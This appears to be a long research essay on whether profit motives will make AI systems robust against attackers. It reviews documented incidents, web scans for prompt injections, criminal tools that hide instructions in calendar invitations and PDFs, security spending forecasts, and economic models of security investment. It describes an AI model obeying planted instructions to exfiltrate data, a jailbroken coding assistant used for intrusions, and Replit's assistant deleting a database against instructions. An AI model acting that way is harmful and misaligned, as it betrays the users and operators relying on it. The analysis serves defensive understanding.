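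Attackers can profit more directly from agents that control money. In March 2025 a thief took about 55 ether, a cryptocurrency, worth roughly $106,000 at the time, from a wallet belonging to AIXBT, an AI agent that posts about cryptocurrency markets. AIXBT's maintainer said that the thief had broken into the control panel and used it to send the agent commands. The model followed a command that appeared to come from its operator, so the weak point was the ordinary software around the model.

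A hacking group linked to China jailbroke Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant, and used it to look for weaknesses in other organisations' networks and write code to exploit them. The Cisco report says that the group reportedly automated 80 to 90% of the attack. Anthropic disclosed the campaign in November 2025 and said that the group had targeted about thirty organisations and broken into a small number of them. The damage due to the jailbreak is hard to estimate, because skilled hackers could have attacked the same targets without Claude, though probably more slowly.

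Two other cases in the OWASP report involved real attackers and AI products, but neither attack depended on fooling a model, so even perfectly robust models would not have prevented them. In one, a package called postmark-mcp connected AI agents to an email service. Its author published fifteen harmless versions and then added a line of code that secretly copied users' messages. In the other, an automated attack program stole the credentials used to publish LiteLLM, a component of many AI agents, and released two versions with a hidden way in for attackers. Users downloaded LiteLLM nearly 47,000 times in the three hours before the bad versions disappeared.

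OWASP also discusses Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a customer's database in 2025 after being told to change nothing. There was no attacker, so this failure doesn't count here.

Judging by these cases, the 2023 observation still mostly holds. Attacks on AI systems now have victims, which was rare in 2023, but the documented losses are tiny compared with the money the systems bring in. The only theft with a published value was of about $106,000, and the thief got in through a control panel. Anthropic and OpenAI together had about $27 billion in revenue in one quarter.

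The true losses are certainly higher than the documented ones. A company that loses confidential files may never learn how a competitor or blackmailer used them, and it has little reason to announce the theft unless the law requires it. It may not even notice the theft. For example, one criminal tool now for sale produces calendar invitations with hidden instructions that tell an AI assistant to upload data and then delete the instructions. Still, undetected theft would have to be thousands of times larger than the known cases to matter much compared with the developers' revenue.

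### What attackers try on the open web

Published incidents are a biased sample, because journalists report the dramatic ones. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a more systematic search for prompt injections. A program searched Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month, for typical phrases such as an order to ignore previous instructions. Google's Gemini model then classified the purpose of the text, and people checked the results. Most of the initial matches were false alarms, since articles about prompt injection often quote examples.

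Many of the genuine ones were jokes, such as hidden text that told AI assistants to change their tone. Some website owners wanted AI summaries of their pages to include extra context. Others told assistants to recommend their business over its competitors, and at least one of these texts seemed to come from an automated marketing tool. To keep AI agents away, a few owners sent them to a page that never finishes loading, which wastes the agent's time and its operator's money.

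Google found only a small number of attempts to steal data. It also found several pages with commands to delete the files on a visitor's computer, but thought these commands were unlikely to work. Most of these seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual website owners. Few if any used the more advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025.

The archive excludes most social media, all pages behind a login, and private email. An attacker who wants a company's documents would probably email someone who works there, as with EchoLeak, so the search could easily have missed the most serious attempts. Still, it suggests that AI agents browsing the ordinary web in early 2026 encountered many nuisances but very few competent criminal attacks.

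### Who bears the loss?

The person who suffers from an attack is often not the one who could have made the model more robust.

| Kind of attack | Who loses first | What the developer may lose | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection that steals data | The user or deployer whose data the system can read | Trust, and sales of products that need more access | EchoLeak (no known victims) |
| Hidden text that promotes a seller | The shopper, and honest competitors | Trust in the assistant's advice | Pages found by Google |
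| Theft from an agent that holds money | The owner of the money | Little, unless customers blame the model | AIXBT (through its control panel) |
| Tricking a company's support assistant | The company's customers | Reputation and repair costs, if it also runs the assistant | Instagram accounts |
| Jailbreak that helps a criminal | People and organisations the criminal attacks | Reputation, and the cost of finding and banning criminals | Claude Code and the China-linked group |

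The victim of a prompt injection is usually a customer of the developer or of a deployer. Customers can complain, demand a refund or leave, which gives the developer some reason to prevent these attacks. But they can only do so if they find out about the attack and realise that the model was at fault. A deployer has to answer to its own customers for a model that it didn't train and can't inspect.

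*Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that AI agents could expose customers and Anthropic itself to security failures and legal obligations, some of which insurance may not cover. The filing also says it is unclear whether contractual limits on liability will hold up. For now, neither Anthropic nor its customers can be sure who would pay for a large loss, and courts may have to decide.

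Jailbreaks are a harder case for the argument that profit will make AI systems robust. The organisations that the China-linked group attacked had no say in how robust Claude Code was, and they would have suffered the same damage whether or not they were Anthropic customers, so their losses are an externality. A criminal who uses a jailbroken model is a customer who got what they wanted. The developer has to worry about its reputation and new laws, but it doesn't automatically lose money when the attack succeeds.

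There is little sign so far that publicity about attacks has lost developers much business. Anthropic got bad publicity from the Claude Code campaign in November 2025 and the Cowork report two months later, but its revenue still grew several times over. At the end of September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, compared with around 1,500 in 2025. Anthropic might have grown faster without the bad publicity, but customers plainly did not leave in large numbers.

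The developers' biggest loss may instead be sales they never make. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, a survey found that 98% of business leaders were unwilling to let AI agents take actions in their core systems, mainly for lack of trust. An agent that can only read and advise is worth less than one that can pay invoices or change customer records, so developers would earn more if they could overcome this reluctance.

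If fear of attacks reduced the two developers' sales by 10%, they would lose about $3 billion a quarter, far more than criminals are known to have stolen from AI systems in any year. The loss would also fall on the companies best placed to improve the models. This risk may be the strongest commercial reason to invest in robustness today.

However, the survey doesn't measure how much of the distrust is due to attackers. A manager may be afraid that the agent will make mistakes, as Replit's did, and a model that resisted every attack could still delete the wrong database. Companies also seem willing to deploy agents before they can protect them. Cisco found that most organisations planned to use AI agents in their business, though only 29% said they were prepared to secure them. Developers may therefore lose fewer sales to security fears than the 98% suggests.

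### Why a larger market attracts more attackers

Google repeated its search on several versions of the archive and found that malicious prompt injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The starting number was small, so the rise may not amount to many pages. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated because AI systems can now do more for whoever controls them and criminals can use AI agents to automate their work.

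Attackers can also buy tools that write prompt injections for them. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* (July 2026) describes such tools on closed criminal forums, with subscriptions starting at around $150 a month. They can hide instructions in emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. Calendar invitations are especially worrying because some calendars add them automatically. An AI assistant may then read the hidden instructions when it summarises the day's meetings, even if the user never opened or accepted the invitation.

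The tools still look experimental. In one example from Proofpoint, a PDF of an ordinary confidentiality agreement contained a hidden instruction to send every spreadsheet to an outside address. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, found nothing wrong with it. But the instruction was in a part of the file that an AI agent might never read, so the attack could well fail. Cybersecurity Dive also describes MessiahGPT, a criminal AI service that writes malicious software, but using it doesn't require fooling a deployed model.

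Proofpoint has seen little use of prompt injection in real attacks. Its researchers suspect that criminals have no strong reason to change their methods while tricking people still works so well. Criminals already know how to make money by fooling an accounts clerk with a fake invoice. AI systems may therefore be safer for now partly because people are still easy to trick.

Growth in the number of AI systems can change the criminal's decision even if the models stay exactly as vulnerable as before. Let N be the number of systems that an attack can reach, p the chance that it works on each one, v the average gain from a success, and C the cost of preparing it. If it costs almost nothing to send another copy, the attack makes money when

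N × p × v > C.

Suppose an attack costs $10,000 to develop, works on one system in a thousand and earns $50 each time it works. Each target is worth 5 cents on average, so the attack breaks even at 200,000 targets. In a market with 20,000 such systems, it would bring in only $1,000, and a rational criminal wouldn't develop it. With two million systems, it would bring in $100,000. A criminal who could rent an equally effective tool for $150 a month would need only 3,000 targets to cover the first month.

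The number of targets can rise faster than the number of products, because many products use the same few models and an attack on one may work on the others. Attackers also gain more from each success as customers let their agents handle more valuable data and make payments. If the number of targets and the gain from each success both grew tenfold, developers would have to cut an attack's success rate to a hundredth of its former level to keep it no more profitable than before.

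## How much is now spent on securing AI, and how does it compare with past research?

Companies already pay to protect their AI systems, even though the known losses from attacks are small. The research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) puts organisations' spending on "securing AI" at $2.8 billion in 2026, and expects it to rise by 68.7% to almost $4.8 billion in 2027 and to reach almost $7.7 billion in 2028.

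These figures are forecasts by the analyst firm Gartner, not totals from company accounts. They were published in August 2026, so even the 2026 figure is partly a prediction. Gartner also sells research to companies that make security products, which would welcome forecasts of a growing market.

### What the money buys

Gartner's category consists of software and platforms that help organisations use AI safely, responsibly and in line with regulations. It covers tools that protect AI models, applications and internal use of AI (Tarre, 2026, *Gartner sees securing AI market hit USD $4.8bn in 2027*). It excludes ordinary security products that use AI.

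| Category | Broad purpose | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI application security | Protecting products built on AI models | $508 million | $851 million |
| AI usage control | Controlling how staff use AI tools | $433 million | $749 million |
| AI governance platforms | Keeping track of AI systems and the rules they must meet | $275 million | $462 million |
| AI gateways | Managing the traffic between a company and the models it uses | $251 million | $429 million |
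| Other | Not specified | $1,368 million | $2,292 million |
| Total | | $2,835 million | $4,783 million |

Much of this spending has little to do with adversarial robustness. Even if nobody attacked its AI systems, a company might buy usage control to stop employees from pasting confidential files into a chatbot, and a governance platform to satisfy a regulator. Application security is the closest match, but it accounts for only 18% of the 2026 total, while the unspecified "other" row accounts for 48%. Companies will probably spend between about $0.5 billion (application security alone) and $2.1 billion (application security, gateways and everything in the "other" row) on protection against attackers in 2026.

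Even the relevant products mostly leave the model unchanged. A bank that buys a filter for its chatbot can block some malicious messages, but it can't retrain a model that belongs to OpenAI or Anthropic. The filter may make the bank's whole system more robust, but the model stays as easy to fool.

Mathur reports in *AI infrastructure spending set to jump 53% to $2.4 trn in 2027* that Gartner also has a much larger forecast for a similarly named category, "AI cybersecurity", with spending of $51 billion in 2026 and $86 billion in 2027. Most of that money goes to conventional security tools with AI built in, according to Software Strategies Blog, a personal blog that analyses Gartner's data. A program that uses AI to spot stolen passwords would count, although it does nothing to protect an AI model. Taking the $51 billion as the budget for securing AI would overstate that budget by a factor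 of about eighteen.

### Comparison with past research

All research on adversarial examples up to September 2025 cost roughly $0.7 billion to $2.7 billion, by the earlier estimate based on the number of papers. Organisations will spend about as much on securing AI in 2026 alone as the upper estimate for those twelve or so years of research. Research at its recent pace costs $150 million to $600 million a year, so yearly spending on securing AI is already about 5 to 19 times as large.

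Spending on securing AI is still far below the level Gleave had in mind. He thought that spending on robustness could match all spending on information security in 2023. Gartner (2025) gives no total for 2023, but reports that organisations and consumers spent $193 billion in 2024. The market for securing AI in 2026 is about 1.5% of that.

Spending on information security has grown since then. In September 2025, *Forecast* (Upadhyay, Canales and colleagues, 2025), Gartner's regular estimate for the industry, projected spending of $244 billion in 2026. A newer edition, available only to Gartner's clients, raises this to $247.5 billion, according to Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner’s $247.5B security forecast makes post-quantum firewall refreshes the only upgrade* (2026). Spending on securing AI is just over 1% of either total.

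| Spending | Amount | Multiple of the 2026 market for securing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Research on adversarial examples, one year at the recent pace | $0.15 to $0.6 billion | 0.05 to 0.2 |
| All such research up to September 2025 | $0.7 to $2.7 billion | 0.2 to 1 |
| Securing AI, 2026 | $2.8 billion | 1 |
| Consumer security software, 2026 | $9.0 billion | 3 |
| Firewall equipment, 2026 | $19.7 billion | 7 |
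| All information security, 2026 | $247.5 billion | 87 |
| All AI spending, 2026 | $2,750 billion | 970 |

One year of information security costs about 90 to 360 times as much as all past research on adversarial examples. If Gleave's prediction is right, nearly all of the increase in spending is still to come, which is consistent with his expectation that the largest sums would come later.

The ratio depends somewhat on which analyst's total is used. IT-Online's *Global security spend to top $300bn in 2026* (2026) reports a forecast of $308 billion for the whole security market from IDC, another research firm. That is about $60 billion more than Gartner's total, a difference more than twenty times the size of the market for securing AI. With either total, securing AI would be about 1% of the security market.

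### How fast the spending is growing

Gartner expects the market to grow by 83% in 2026, 69% in 2027 and about 60% in 2028. Software Strategies Blog reports that Gartner expects the market to reach $16.4 billion in 2030, which would be 4.4% of security spending. That total implies growth of about 46% a year between 2028 and 2030.

If the market reached $16.4 billion in 2030 and then grew by 50% a year, faster than Gartner expects just before that date, it would match the 2024 total for information security in about 2036. At 25% a year, it would take until about 2041. Nobody can forecast a young market that far ahead, but the calculation shows that even with very fast growth, the market would take a decade or more to reach the sums in Gleave's essay. Transformative AI could arrive sooner, or it could cause a sudden jump in spending.

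AI agents and assistants are the products most exposed to prompt injection, and Mathur reports that Gartner expects spending on them to rise from $30 billion in 2026 to $67 billion in 2027. Spending on securing AI would also grow quickly, but more slowly, so it would fall from about 9 cents for every dollar spent on these products in 2026 to 7 cents in 2027.

This comparison is only suggestive, because securing AI covers more than agents and Gartner doesn't divide the AI market the way company accounts do. Gartner's 2026 forecast for all generative AI models is $28 billion, but the Anthropic revenue given in the previous section comes to about $33 billion for the first three quarters alone ($16.29 billion for the first half and $16.96 billion for the third quarter). Gartner must count much of that revenue in some other category. Securing AI rises slightly as a share of all AI spending, from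 0.10% in 2026 to 0.12% in 2027, but most AI spending is on servers, data centres and other infrastructure.

Security spending doesn't always follow losses. In its September 2026 forecast, Gartner added $1.08 billion to its estimate for firewall equipment in 2027, according to Software Strategies Blog. That increase is larger than the entire market it expects for AI application security that year. The reason is post-quantum cryptography, which uses ciphers designed to resist future quantum computers. Many installed firewalls can't run these ciphers, and US government guidance calls for networking equipment to use only approved ones by 2030. Buyers are replacing firewalls to meet that deadline, although no thief has yet used a quantum computer against them.

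Something similar may explain part of the market for securing AI. The only theft with a published value in the previous section was worth about $106,000, and organisations will spend more than 26,000 times that amount on securing AI in 2026. Some are probably guarding against losses they expect or can't see, which is encouraging for the profit argument. Others may be buying whatever an auditor asks for, which gives them less reason to check whether the product stops attacks.

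### How much pays for new knowledge?

The market figure is what customers pay for products such as filters, monitoring and access controls, while the research figure estimates what it cost to study attacks and defences and publish the results. If another thousand offices buy a filter, that may prevent many attacks, but nobody learns how to build a better filter as a result.

Some of what customers pay does fund research, because vendors spend part of their revenue on developing products. Let M be the size of the market, r the share of revenue that vendors spend on research and development, and k the share of that spending that goes to finding new attacks and defences. The rest goes to ordinary engineering, such as making a filter work with a customer's email system. The market then pays for research worth

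M × r × k.

If r is 20% and k is 10%, the 2026 market pays for about $57 million of research; if r is 30% and k is 25%, it pays for about $213 million. These shares are assumptions, not figures from vendors' accounts. They imply that a $2.8 billion market might add less new research each year than the academic field already produces, and at best a similar amount. With the same shares, the market that Gartner expects in 2030 would pay for $0.3 billion to $1.2 billion of research a year, which would be a substantial increase but far less than a hundredfold one.

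Start-ups may do more research than their sales would support, because they can also spend their investors' money. Software Strategies Blog says that venture funding for securing AI is running ahead of the market. But vendors compete with each other and have reasons to keep their discoveries private, so ten of them might each pay to learn how to detect the same hidden instruction. Academic researchers also repeat each other's work, but they can read about it first.

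Commercial research has advantages too. A vendor sees attacks on real customers and loses sales if its product blocks too many harmless messages. The academic defences that Carlini broke didn't have to pass such a test. A smaller research budget could therefore achieve more if spent on better problems.

### The developers' own budgets

Spending by developers may matter more than the whole market for protective products, because developers can change the models themselves. No major developer appears to publish how much it spends on robustness. Safety staff, safeguard classifiers (separate models that screen the main model's inputs or outputs) and computing time for testing are internal costs, so a market forecast based on customers' purchases would miss most of them.

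A robustness budget would also be hard to define. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests may also make it more polite and better at following instructions. Restricting which files an agent can open reduces the damage from both prompt injection and honest mistakes. A developer could report a large or a small robustness budget for the same work, depending on how it divided these costs.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion in the same months of 2025, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). At the 2026 rate, 1% of this spending would be about $180 million a year and 3% would be about $540 million, which is close to the range for a year of academic research on adversarial examples worldwide. Anthropic could match the entire field by redirecting a few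 per cent of its computing spending, a change that outsiders might not notice.

How much the largest developers spend on robustness research is unknown. If they spend almost nothing, total research has grown only modestly since 2023. If each spends several hundred million dollars a year, their research effort may already be several times larger than the academic one, and the effect that Gleave predicted would be further along than Gartner's figures suggest. Even then, their combined spending would be far below the $193 billion spent on information security in 2024.

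Much of a developer's spending would also go to running defences rather than inventing them. Suppose a safeguard classifier adds 1% to the cost of answering each question. The developer would spend more on screening as customers asked more questions, so its robustness budget could rise even if its researchers learned nothing new.

Some costs would not appear in any budget. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. A delay could cost a company more than a large research team if its sales depend on having a leading model. It might give the company time to improve its defences, but the lost revenue doesn't pay for research. Security concerns can also include theft of the model or misuse by staff, so the delay can't simply count as spending on robustness.

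Profit may not be the only reason Anthropic spends money on securing its AI. It is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can generally elect a majority of the company's directors. If Anthropic has a large robustness budget, the reason might be this purpose as much as customers' fear of attacks. To test the profit argument properly, we would need to know what developers without such a commitment spend on robustness.

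### Bounties, grants and acquisitions

Developers can also offer bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who find a flaw, such as a jailbreak or a prompt injection, and report it privately. This money goes directly toward new knowledge about attacks, and a developer can use each report to train its model or improve its filters.

The bounties developers pay are too small to change the totals. Even a generous programme of 1,000 bounties a year at $25,000 each would cost $25 million, less than 1% of the 2026 market for securing AI.

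But developers get more work from bounties than they pay for. Suppose 200 people each spend 40 hours trying to win one $25,000 prize. The developer gets 8,000 hours of attempts, or about four years of full-time work, for roughly $3 an hour. It also learns something from the failures, since a flaw that 200 people could not find is probably hard to find. However, bounties pay people to find particular attacks, so a developer may fix a hundred reported flaws without knowing how to prevent the next one, much as KataGo's developer did with each new ring of stones.

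Adding government and charitable grants to the estimate for academic research would count money twice, because the grants pay for many of the salaries and computers that the estimate already includes.

Acquisitions involve much larger sums but are even harder to interpret. Gartner says a wave of start-ups is entering AI application security and usage control, and it expects larger security companies to buy them. The purchase price goes to the start-up's founders and investors, so it doesn't fund research directly, although the hope of a sale helps other founders raise money. The price also reflects the sales the buyer expects in later years, so adding it to the market forecast would count some of the same money twice.

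Companies often combine several acquisitions into one total in their accounts. Software Strategies Blog's *Security vendors are outgrowing Gartner’s 12.7% forecast* (2026) finds that the security company CrowdStrike paid $881.4 million for acquisitions in the first half of its financial year, and that Akamai paid $191.2 million in a single quarter. These totals don't separate spending on protecting AI models from spending on other kinds of security.

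The largest deals are mainly for things other than securing AI. Proofpoint, for example, is buying Varonis for $6.3 billion, more than twice what all organisations will spend on securing AI in 2026. Varonis sells data security, which means controlling who can open a company's files and detecting misuse of that access. Such controls can limit the damage if an attacker takes over an AI agent, but they don't make the agent harder to fool.

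## How much robustness would a profit-seeking company buy?

A profit-maximising company will stop paying for protection before its systems are fully secure. It usually buys the cheapest and most effective measures first, so each further million dollars prevents less damage than the one before. Eventually, spending another million would reduce the expected loss by less than a million, and the company is better off accepting the remaining risk. The loss it still expects is called its residual loss.

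Companies could therefore respond to incentives as the profit argument predicts and still leave their systems exploitable. How exploitable the systems remain depends on how quickly the returns from protection diminish and how much of the loss from attacks the company bears.

### The Gordon–Loeb model

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) turned this reasoning into a formula. Let v be the probability that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing extra on security, and let L be the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that anyone attacks. The examples here assume that someone will attack, so L is just the loss. Without extra spending, the company expects to lose v × L.

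Suppose that spending z reduces the probability of a successful attack, or breach, to

v / (az + 1),

where a measures how effective the spending is. If a is one per million dollars, the first million halves the probability. Halving it again takes another two million, and the next halving takes four million more.

The company pays z and still expects to lose vL / (az + 1), so it wants to minimise

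z + vL / (az + 1).

One more dollar of spending reduces the expected loss by avL / (az + 1)² dollars. The company should stop when this equals one dollar, which happens when az + 1 = √(avL). The best spending is therefore

z* = (√(avL) − 1) / a.

If avL is 1 or less, even the first dollar prevents less than a dollar of loss, and the company should spend nothing.

Suppose v is 20%, L is $100 million and a is one per million dollars. Then avL is 20, and its square root is about 4.47. The company spends about $3.5 million on security, which cuts the probability of a breach to 4.5% and the expected loss to $4.5 million. The total is $7.9 million, compared with an expected loss of $20 million if it spent nothing.

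*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a guide to using the model, has an almost identical example in which a company invests one million dollars at a time.

| Total spending | Probability of a breach | Expected loss | Saved by the last million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20% | $20.0 million | |
| $1 million | 10% | $10.0 million | $10.0 million |
| $2 million | 6.7% | $6.7 million | $3.3 million |
| $3 million | 5% | $5.0 million | $1.7 million |
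| $4 million | 4% | $4.0 million | $1.0 million |
| $5 million | 3.3% | $3.3 million | $0.7 million |

The company in the guide stops at $4 million because the fourth million saves exactly what it costs. If it could spend any amount, it would choose about $3.5 million.

That is about 17% of the original expected loss. With this formula, the best spending never exceeds 25% of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb found a ceiling of about 37% for two broader families of formulas. Researchers later extended the 37% ceiling to many other formulas but also found exceptions, according to *Investing in Cybersecurity*.

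The previous section estimated that organisations will spend $0.5 billion to $2.1 billion on protecting AI systems from attackers in 2026. If they followed the 37% rule, they would have to expect losses of roughly $1.4 billion to $5.7 billion or more without that protection. Documented losses from attacks are far smaller, so known attacks alone don't explain the spending.

### When the loss grows or falls on someone else

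The harm from jailbreaks often falls on outsiders. Suppose that the company bears only a quarter of the $100 million loss and outsiders bear the rest. It will act as if L were $25 million and spend only $1.2 million. The probability of a breach falls only to 8.9%, instead of 4.5%, so the total expected loss is twice as large, at $8.9 million. The company bears $2.2 million of this and outsiders bear $6.7 million. If the company's share of the loss were 5% or less, it would spend nothing.

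Spending rises with the stakes, but more slowly. If the company bears the whole loss and L rises a hundredfold to $10 billion, its best spending rises only about 12.6-fold, to $43.7 million. The probability of a breach falls to 0.45%, but the residual loss still rises tenfold, to $44.7 million.

This result depends on how quickly the returns from security spending diminish. The table compares three possibilities, with v at 20% and z in millions of dollars. The first two belong to one of Gordon and Loeb's two families of formulas, and the third to the other.

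| Probability of a breach after spending z | Best spending if L is $100 million | Residual loss | Best spending if L is $10 billion | Residual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v / (z + 1) | $3.5 million | $4.5 million | $43.7 million | $44.7 million |
| v / (z + 1)² | $2.4 million | $1.7 million | $14.9 million | $7.9 million |
| v^(z + 1) | $2.2 million | $0.6 million | $5.0 million | $0.6 million |

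With the third formula, each additional million spent cuts the probability of a breach to a fifth of its previous level. The residual loss then stays constant however much is at stake, and the company only has to spend modestly more to keep it there as the stakes rise.

Ciphers have this property because each extra binary digit in a secret key doubles the number of keys an attacker must try, at almost no cost to the defender. Gleave's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes how cryptographers broke the Data Encryption Standard of 1975 by 1999, largely because its keys were too short. Its successor, adopted in 2001, has been widely scrutinised and still appears secure in practice. If someone found a comparable defence for AI systems, companies with more at stake could make their systems very secure. Nobody has measured which formula fits AI best, but slow progress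 in defending image classifiers and Go programs suggests that their defences are much less effective than ciphers.

Who bears the loss also matters more when a good defence is available. If a company bears only a quarter of the loss instead of all of it, the total expected loss doubles under the first formula but quadruples under the third. A company that bears the whole loss would use an effective defence to remove nearly all of the risk, so outsiders suffer more when the company has little reason to use it.

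The third formula also implies that a company may rationally leave a very vulnerable system unprotected. If an attack on a $100 million asset has a 99% chance of success and a is still one per million dollars, the first dollar of protection prevents slightly less than a dollar of expected loss, so the company should spend nothing. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a firm trying to keep the planned sale of a business unit secret. So many people may know about the sale that even mild secrecy would cost too much. An AI assistant that a determined attacker can almost always fool may be similar, and its owner might do better to limit the files and accounts the assistant can reach.

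### What the model leaves out

Gordon and Loeb consider a company that buys known security measures. They treat a, the effectiveness of the spending, as fixed, so the company decides how many filters to buy but not whether to look for a better kind. They also assume that even a very small payment buys some protection. Research is different because a company may have to pay for years of work before it learns whether a defence is possible. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that if a measure has a large enough fixed cost, the best choice may be to buy none of it.

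They also take the probability of an attack as given. But criminals respond to defences, and might leave a hardened system alone because attacking it no longer pays. A company would then gain more from its spending than the formula predicts. If the criminals move to a less protected competitor, though, some of that gain is the competitor's loss, and companies may spend more on protection than is good for them as a group. Attackers may instead keep looking until they find a way around the defence, and the company then gains less than it expected.

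The formula also requires numbers that nobody knows. Gordon and Loeb admit there is no simple procedure for estimating the probabilities. Estimating them is particularly difficult for AI systems, because a model that resisted nearly every known attack can become easy to exploit within a day when someone finds a new jailbreak.

Finally, Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses. They assume that a company is risk-neutral, so it regards a 1% chance of losing $100 million as no worse than a certain loss of $1 million. They consider this unrealistic for very large losses, because managers would pay much more than the expected loss to avoid the risk. Such caution would increase spending. However, a company can't lose more than it owns, so a company worth $1 billion that caused a $10 billion catastrophe would bear at most a tenth of the loss. Under the first formula, it would accept a probability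 of catastrophe roughly three times as high as if it had to bear the full loss.

### One developer and several competing deployers

In Gordon and Loeb's model, one company owns the system, pays to protect it and suffers the loss. With AI, different companies often fill these roles. Tsoy's model, for example, has one developer and several competing deployers. The deployers might be travel agencies that use the developer's language model as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, but the developer bears no direct loss.

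The companies make their decisions in this order:

1. The developer decides how much to invest in making its model safer.
2. The developer and each deployer negotiate a fee for using the model.
3. Each deployer decides how much to invest in further safety training.
4. The deployers compete for customers by choosing how much to produce.

At each step, a company chooses what will earn it the most profit, given what has already happened and what it expects to follow.

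Tsoy measures investment by the number of examples used for safety training. Let n be the developer's investment and k the deployer's own. The avoidable cost of accidents, per unit that a deployer sells, is

b / (k + n^ρ)^β.

Here b measures how costly accidents are, and β measures how quickly extra training prevents them. The number ρ is between 0 and 1 because the developer's general examples are less useful to a deployer than examples from its own business. If ρ is 0.5, for example, 10,000 examples from the developer are as useful as 100 of the deployer's own. Tsoy notes that this formula has the same form as one of Gordon and Loeb's.

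Each deployer has a target level of safety that depends on how much accidents would reduce its profit. If the developer provides less than that, the deployer pays to make up the difference. If the developer invests a little more, the deployers invest less and the total stays at the target. If the developer exceeds the target, the deployers invest nothing and the developer alone determines how safe the products are.

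Competition raises the deployers' target above the level that would maximise the industry's combined profit. When one travel agency reduces its accident costs, it can sell more, partly by taking customers from other agencies. The agency benefits from all the extra sales, but the industry as a whole gains less because the other agencies lose business. If there are five deployers, β is 1, and their products are close substitutes (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), Tsoy's formulas give a target about 1.9 times the level that would maximise combined profit.

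This doesn't mean that the products are too safe for society, because industry profit leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers. Once that harm is included, the target may be too low. More competition among deployers can also make products less safe in absolute terms, because each deployer has lower sales and profits and therefore less to gain from preventing accidents.

The developer's incentive is weaker because it has already paid for its safety training by the time it negotiates the fees, and deployers have no reason to give it the whole benefit. Suppose the two sides have equal bargaining power, ρ is 0.5 and deployers pay by subscription. The developer then invests only a quarter of what would maximise the industry's profit, as long as deployers are still adding their own training. Charging by the amount of text processed, as many AI companies do, reduces its investment further.

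If deployers can make up for a developer's underinvestment in robustness, the underinvestment wastes money but doesn't make the products less safe. A hundred travel agencies, for example, each pay for training that the developer could have done once for all of them. But if only the developer can fix a weakness, its underinvestment leaves every product less robust.

Tsoy then considers minimum safety standards. A standard for finished products has no effect if it is below the deployers' target. If it is above the target, deployers invest enough to comply, and the developer invests at least as much as before. A standard for the developer's model makes the developer invest more and the deployers less, but total safety doesn't fall. A moderate standard for the model also increases the industry's profit if the deployers were still investing, because the developer takes over work that each of them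 would otherwise repeat. If either kind of standard is too strict, deployers may stop using the model or the developer may leave the market.

In Tsoy's model, changing how the developer and the deployers divide an existing loss doesn't change investment, because a developer that has to pay part of the cost of accidents charges a higher fee. New liability for harm that neither side previously paid for can increase investment, as long as safety training can prevent enough of that harm. Otherwise it mainly reduces profits, and with them the incentive to invest.

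Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks and considers smaller errors that become predictably less frequent as training data increases. He also assumes that regulators can check compliance perfectly and that safety training never makes the model less useful. These assumptions are all questionable for adversarial robustness. An attacker looks for whichever errors remain, so halving the number of errors may not halve the damage, and the best defences for image classifiers still make them less accurate.

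### Buyers cannot easily recognise a robust system

So far, we have assumed that companies know how much protection they are getting for their money. In practice, a customer choosing between two AI assistants can compare prices and try out features but may not know which assistant is harder to attack. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described a similar problem in the used car market, where sellers know more than buyers about which cars are bad ("lemons"). Buyers who can't tell the difference will pay only the price of an average car. Owners of good cars then keep them, so the average car on sale gets worse and the price falls further.

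Suppose a robust assistant would save a customer $1 million a year in losses and cost its developer an extra $600,000 a year to provide. Both sides would gain if the customer paid an extra $800,000 a year for it. But if the customer believes that only half of the assistants advertised as robust really are, it will pay at most $500,000 extra. A developer that made its assistant robust would then lose at least $100,000 a year on each customer. Honest developers will stop providing robustness, and customers will eventually learn to ignore claims about it.

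AI seems especially prone to this problem because even experts struggle to judge defences, and a purchasing manager at an insurance company is unlikely to do better. Carlini and his colleagues showed how hard defences are to judge when they broke thirteen of them in 2020.

Large customers can test the products, though. A bank could hire professional attackers for a few weeks before letting an assistant read its customers' emails, and refuse to buy it if it fails. Smaller customers benefit too if the developer sells everyone the same model, so a few demanding buyers may be enough to improve the whole market. A developer could also promise to repay customers for losses from attacks, much as banks do for card fraud. The promise would be a believable sign of quality because it would be expensive for the seller of a fragile system.

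However, a test shows only that particular attackers failed within a particular number of weeks. The developer may change the model a month later, and the bank would have to test it again. Customers' tests therefore reward developers for resisting attacks that professional testers already know. They give developers much less reason to prepare for an attack that nobody has invented yet, since two products that pass the test look equally good to the bank.

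### Competitors can copy a published defence

Robustness research has some properties of a public good, which many people can use at once and which is hard to keep from those who haven't paid. If a developer publishes a better defence, its competitors can use it without paying for the failed experiments that came before.

The Gordon–Loeb formula shows how large this effect can be. If research made security spending four times as effective, raising a from 1 to 4, the company above with a 20% chance of losing $100 million could cut its spending from $3.5 million to $2.0 million. Its residual loss would still fall from $4.5 million to $2.2 million. The company would save about $3.7 million in total, which is the most it would pay for the research.

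If a hundred companies face the same risk, the discovery is worth about $370 million to them together. A $50 million research project would be an excellent investment for the group, but no single company would pay for it, and each would prefer to wait for another to do the work.

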